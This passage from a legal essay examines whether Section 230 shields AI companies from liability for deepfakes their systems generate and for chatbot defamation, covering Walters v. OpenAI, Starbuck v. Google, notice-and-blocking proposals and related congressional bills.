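Congress has already created one duty to remove deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of the victim's notice and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. They had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, so the duty did not yet bind X when the Grok images spread in January.

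Goodyear objects that the Act covers only intimate images, so it does not protect the Baltimore educator. Only the government can enforce it against a platform, and he notes that there have been few cases in similar settings where victims could not sue. He also criticizes the Act for making no exceptions for protected speech. Courts already weigh free speech in right of publicity cases, so a parody of a celebrity or a comment on a politician's policies would often be lawful.

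The objections about scope and enforcement are persuasive. The objection about speech is weaker, because a platform has to decide whether to remove a deepfake long before any court considers it. Courts use five tests to balance the right of publicity against free speech, according to a summary that *Dignity and Deepfakes* cites. A moderator who is unsure how a court would apply them has good reason to remove the image, much as a moderator does under the Act.

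The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right over one's voice and likeness, is closer to Goodyear's proposal. It would cover nonsexual deepfakes, allow private lawsuits and make exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Goodyear mentions that such a law could perhaps settle the dispute over Section 230. The version introduced in the Senate in 2024 would do so by stating that it is an intellectual property law for purposes of Section 230. If Congress passed it, that version would therefore overcome *CCBill*. No argument about state law can do that in the Ninth Circuit unless that court or the Supreme Court changes the rule.

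### What a court-made duty might look like

Goodyear expects platforms to respond to liability under the right of publicity much as they did to *Tiffany v. eBay* in trademark law. He studied the trademark policies of 45 platforms and found that their notice procedures vary. Together, the platforms requested 39 distinct kinds of information in a notice. Seventeen let an accused user respond with a counter-notice, and nine offered extra protections. Goodyear used only public documents, so the study cannot show how quickly platforms act or how many lawful listings they remove.

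These numbers weaken his comparison with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He counts counter-notices among the advantages of intellectual property takedown systems. But where no statute provides for counter-notices, 28 of the 45 platforms had no procedure for them in their public policies. A court-made system for deepfakes could easily have the same gap.

Goodyear also predicts that courts would create similar duties in other areas of law if Congress repealed Section 230. This is plausible for defamation, because CompuServe would have had a weaker defense in *Cubby* if someone had complained to it about the material.

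Graeme Dinwoodie, a trademark scholar who reviewed Goodyear's work, points out that removing an immunity does not itself create liability. The victim still has to prove that the platform did something unlawful. In a right of publicity case against X, she would have to show that X itself, not just the user, used her identity for its advantage. Goodyear's examples of noncommercial advantage, such as revenge and prurience, are motives of the person who made the deepfake. She could instead argue that X is secondarily liable for the user's wrong. But if courts extended the reasoning of *Cox* beyond copyright, knowing about the image would not be enough to make X liable.

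### Goodyear on images Grok generates

Goodyear's Lawfare essay discusses Section 230 as an immunity for what *users* do and does not address whether it covers images that Grok generates. The proposal in *Dignity and Deepfakes* similarly concerns liability for "hosting users' misappropriations of another's likeness." His position on xAI as a provider must therefore be inferred, and his work supports more than one inference.

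Goodyear writes that developers choose the training material and that the AI system then creates a new work. If so, the user is not the only source of the image, and xAI is probably at least partly responsible for it, which would be enough to deny xAI immunity. In his copyright essay, however, he would treat an AI system as a legal person separate from its developer. If a court did the same under Section 230, xAI could argue that the image came from another information content provider, Grok. Goodyear has not applied the idea this way, and a plaintiff could reply that xAI helped develop the image by designing and running the system.

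A victim who sued xAI under the right of publicity might not need an answer. If that right is intellectual property, Section 230 protects neither a provider nor a host against the claim. The accountant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft cannot avoid the statute this way, because the natural claim is defamation, which nobody classifies as intellectual property.

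## A chatbot's false accusation: Perault, Volokh, Miers and the bills in Congress

A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary contained a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first over defamatory output from a chatbot.

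Walters lost in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Georgia judge ruled against him for several independent reasons. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, so the output did not communicate a fact to him. Walters was a public figure and could not show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He also had no evidence of negligence, and he admitted suffering no actual damages.

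These reasons all come from defamation law, not Section 230. The accountant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft might do better on each of them. She is probably not a public figure, and if a client believed the chatbot and left, she would have both a reader who was convinced and a financial loss. Whether the provider has immunity could therefore decide her case.

### Who created the accusation?

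Riehl asked about a real lawsuit and did not mention embezzlement. The accusation first appeared in ChatGPT's answer, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for it. That would make the company an information content provider, and it would not have immunity for the accusation.

Matt Perault, who ran a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina and now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expected courts to reason this way. *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (Perault, 2023) contrasted Twitter, which does not write its users' tweets, with a language model that drafts text. He thought a model might still qualify for immunity if it only ranked search results or highlighted passages in them.

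Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not cover what a chatbot makes up. In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), he said the law assumes that whoever creates content is liable for it. His opinion does not bind courts, and he gave it 27 years after Congress passed the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark about AI-generated poetry and polemics at a Supreme Court argument in 2023, but the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

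Eugene Volokh makes the most detailed case against immunity in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). In a draft section posted as *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, he considers the objection that a chatbot derives its words from text other people wrote, and replies that everyone else does too. A blogger who reposts someone's accusation is immune, but one who assembles single words from many websites into a new accusation is its author.

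Volokh also points out that under Section 230 the victim can normally sue the person who wrote the post, at least in theory. If OpenAI were immune, Walters would have had no claim against anyone for creating the accusation. Readers may also trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's blog post.

Jess Miers, who now teaches law at the University of Akron, disagreed with Perault in a March 2023 Techdirt reply, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user asks and builds its answers from third-party text. Courts had already protected Google's autocomplete suggestions and the snippets it generates to summarize search results. She compared ChatGPT to the "additional comments" box on Roommates.com, which kept its immunity because the site did not tell users what to write. When a reader questioned the point about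 third-party text, Miers conceded that it was not her strongest argument. She wrote that her best argument was that the user who writes the prompt creates the content.

That argument works poorly for Walters. A comments box displays what a user typed, but Riehl had typed nothing defamatory. Even a user with bad intentions may not be the only author. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the lawsuit over fraudulent Facebook ads, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg discussed a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's advertising tool for an ad about earning 10% a week. The tool added a sales pitch aimed at people tired of living paycheck to paycheck. According to *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such language without the scammers' inspiration, but considered it "still the creation of Meta."

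Miers has since changed her mind. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, published in January 2026, she says chatbots do more than remix other people's content. In her view, they express their developers' editorial choices, so the developers are at least partial creators and Section 230 doesn't protect them. She would still hesitate to hold a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them.

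### Designs that might keep immunity

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that the answer depends on how a system produces its text. An older version of ChatGPT stated that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The three suspect that the model associated him with the subject because he writes about it.

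A model that composes new text from patterns in its training data is unlikely to get immunity in many cases, while one that only quotes existing pages has a much better chance because it resembles a search engine. But when someone asked one quoting system what to do during a seizure, it returned the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. Section 230 would protect the quoted words, but perhaps not any harmful meaning the system created by removing their context.

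Many chatbots fall between these designs because they search for sources and then paraphrase them. If a newspaper falsely reported that the accountant had stolen money, and a chatbot accurately summarized the report, the chatbot's provider would have a reasonable claim to immunity. If the chatbot attached the accountant's name to a report about somebody else, the chatbot itself would have created the error. Citing the report could add to the harm by making the false claim more credible.

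Henderson and his co-authors also identify an incentive for companies to be less careful. Companies often pay contractors to write model answers that train a chatbot to behave more safely, but this makes the company look more like the author of what the chatbot says. Ratings from ordinary users keep the company further from the content, but users can manipulate them. A court that looked only at the source of the training material could therefore reward the less careful company. The material contribution test partly avoids this problem because it depends on who contributed to what made the statement *unlawful*, and training a chatbot to be more accurate does not make it invent an embezzlement.

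### What courts had decided by December 2026

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. *Bouck* is the closest ruling, but it concerned an advertising tool, and Seeborg had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts it with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal district court held that a website does not lose immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts. The two decisions are compatible, since a moderation tool removes other people's content and Meta's tool generated some of its own. In 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI-generated search summaries as Google's own words, as Techdirt reported, but it was not applying Section 230.

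The question could have come up in *Starbuck v. Google*, but Google did not ask for dismissal under Section 230. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over false accusations by its chatbots. He had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and then dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google moved to dismiss, arguing that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice, the level of fault a public figure must prove. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), under a lenient Delaware standard that requires only that the plaintiff could conceivably win.

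AI companies may have good reason to avoid the issue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a defendant who can win on ordinary defamation grounds gains little by risking an adverse ruling on its broader protections. Some plaintiffs avoid the issue too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenage boy who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that the chatbot was a defective product.

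### Volokh's notice-and-blocking

Even if the provider had no immunity, the accountant would have to prove it was at fault. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh explains that a public figure must show that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the likelihood that it was. A private person can usually recover for proven harm by showing negligence.

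Volokh concedes that a company designing a chatbot will rarely know that it will defame a particular person, but the company can find out later. In his example, ChatGPT invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with supporting quotations attributed to real publications. Once R.R. tells the company, it can check the publications and the court records. Under *notice-and-blocking*, the company must then take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation. If it does not act fairly promptly, it is communicating a statement it knows is false, or at least recklessly ignoring the risk.

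Volokh says the company could keep a table of false assertions and check the chatbot's answers against it before users see them. He does not expect the company to retrain the model, and he admits that the filter would miss some paraphrases and block some harmless sentences. If a credible source had made an accusation and the person disputed it, he is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate who was right, but an invented quotation is a much easier case.

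Starbuck's allegations show how hard specific notices can be to use. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent two more letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. The 22 statements he sued over came after those letters and include references to an invented ex-wife, accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he pleaded guilty to shooting a man in the leg.

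If Google ignored repeated warnings, that would support a finding of recklessness. But a filter that blocked the white supremacist claim would not have caught the claim about the shooting. Adams noted that she did not know which statements, if any, the letters had identified. A provider could block every criminal accusation against someone who had complained, but that would also suppress a true one later. Volokh's proposal requires only reasonable steps, so courts would have to decide how much a company must block beyond the reported statement.

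Negligence could cover some of the cases that notices miss. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh compares a chatbot that defames people to a product with a design defect. A plaintiff would identify a feasible precaution that the company failed to take, such as checking whether quotations exist, omitting quotation marks when it could not verify a quotation, or having the system recheck an accusation of misconduct before displaying it.

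Walters had argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. The judge rejected this because it would have made OpenAI liable however careful it was. Volokh's version avoids that objection, but it would require expert evidence, and Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert. The accountant would also have to overcome the disclaimers. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future. Volokh thinks they are not enough. *Walters* is a poor test of that question because Riehl was skeptical of the chatbot, while a client might simply believe it.

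### How Volokh's duty differs from Goodyear's

Like Goodyear's notice-and-revision, Volokh's duty begins when someone complains and requires the company to change what its system will produce. The legal theories are different. Volokh treats the accusation as the company's own speech, and the notice helps to prove that the company was at fault. For Goodyear, the AI system is the direct infringer, and the notice helps to make the developer secondarily liable for the infringement.

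Much of the difference comes from how copyright and defamation law treat fault. Direct copyright infringement does not require fault, so treating Anthropic as the direct infringer of Taylor Swift's lyrics could make it liable for a copy it had no reason to expect. Goodyear uses secondary liability to avoid that result. In practice, defamation law almost always requires at least negligence, so Volokh can call the company the speaker without making it automatically liable, and he does not need a fictitious person.

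This also protects Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal from *Cox v. Sony*, the decision that undermines Goodyear's proposal, because notice-and-blocking does not depend on anyone else's wrongdoing. But courts would have to agree that Section 230 does not apply. Volokh compares AI companies to bookstores, which can be liable once they learn that a book contains a specific libel. Under *Zeran*, Section 230 shields online hosts from that rule, so the comparison helps the accountant only if the statute does not cover the provider.

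Goodyear would generally not hold a developer liable for what its chatbot says before anyone complains, whereas Volokh would let a private person sue over the first false accusation if a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. The difference matters because reputations can suffer quickly. The accountant may not learn of the accusation until clients are already leaving, and a notice may then help her keep only those who remain.

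### Could the chatbot be "another" content provider?

OpenAI could make the same argument that xAI might make about Grok's images. If ChatGPT were a legal person, as Goodyear proposes for copyright, the accusation against Walters would have come from *another* content provider. Goodyear has not applied his idea to defamation, so this extension is an inference.

The argument would probably fail. A court would first have to decide that software qualifies as a "person or entity" under the statute. Even then, OpenAI would remain at least partly responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. Miers also rejects the premise, because she thinks chatbots are tightly controlled systems and not autonomous actors. Cox told Marketplace that people, not algorithms, will be responsible in the end.

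The argument would also defeat Goodyear's purpose, which is to let courts consider whether the company behind the system should be secondarily liable. Under Section 230, treating the system as a person would make the company immune even after notice and leave the accountant with a claim only against a chatbot that owns nothing. So someone who accepts the fiction that the system is a person in copyright law has good reason to reject it under Section 230.

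### Proposals and bills in Congress

Perault predicted that companies would not have immunity, and he feared that they would then face suits under the laws of every state, restrict what their models could do and suppress lawful speech to be safe. Large companies could absorb the legal costs more easily than startups.

The first fear looks exaggerated for the largest companies, since Google now puts generated answers at the top of its search results without assurance of immunity. The concern about startups is more persuasive. Goldman counted at least six defense lawyers from three firms in *Walters*, where the plaintiff admitted he had no damages. An immunity that ended such cases early would be worth a lot to a small company.

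Perault considered two amendments to Section 230. Congress could delete the words "in part" from the definition of an information content provider, or it could state that a language model answering a user's query is not one. He thought the first would protect technology companies too broadly and the second would give AI companies too little reason to prevent illegal content. He preferred a separate law that would give language models limited immunity for about two years, with exceptions such as active involvement in federal crimes. The law would enable companies to share data with researchers, and publicly funded committees would study the effects. He doubted that Congress would pass any of this.

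People like the accountant would have borne much of the harm from the experiment, and they might have had no remedy while it lasted. Congress could also require companies to share data without giving them immunity. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, agrees with Perault about what the statute means but argues that nobody has justified a liability shield for language models. Miers now also favors a new immunity, tailored to content that users and AI systems produce together. The idea is hers, not Reason's, and her article does not spell out the terms.

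Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. Under the bill, Section 230 would no longer have limited civil claims or criminal charges against an online service if the underlying conduct involved the service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill defined generative AI as a system that can produce novel text, images, audio or other media from prompts or other data that a person provides. It would have kept the protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz objected, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

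The bill would have removed one defense without making any provider liable, so the accountant would still have had to prove defamation and fault. Henderson and his co-authors remark that the bill's introduction suggests that existing law might protect AI. Its sponsors could equally have introduced it as a precaution, in case a court decided that the law does.

The bill's wording was also broader than the problem. A social network that used generative AI to moderate posts might have lost its immunity for a post its system wrongly left up, which is close to the result the court rejected in *Ryan*. The bill could also have exposed a provider to liability when its chatbot merely corrected the grammar of an accusation a user had written. Reason opposes a blanket exclusion because of problems like these and would let courts distinguish between cases.

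In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. That December, Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after two years. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. Repeal would matter most to hosts, for whom Goodyear expects courts to create takedown duties. It would affect chatbot providers less because Section 230 probably doesn't protect them now.
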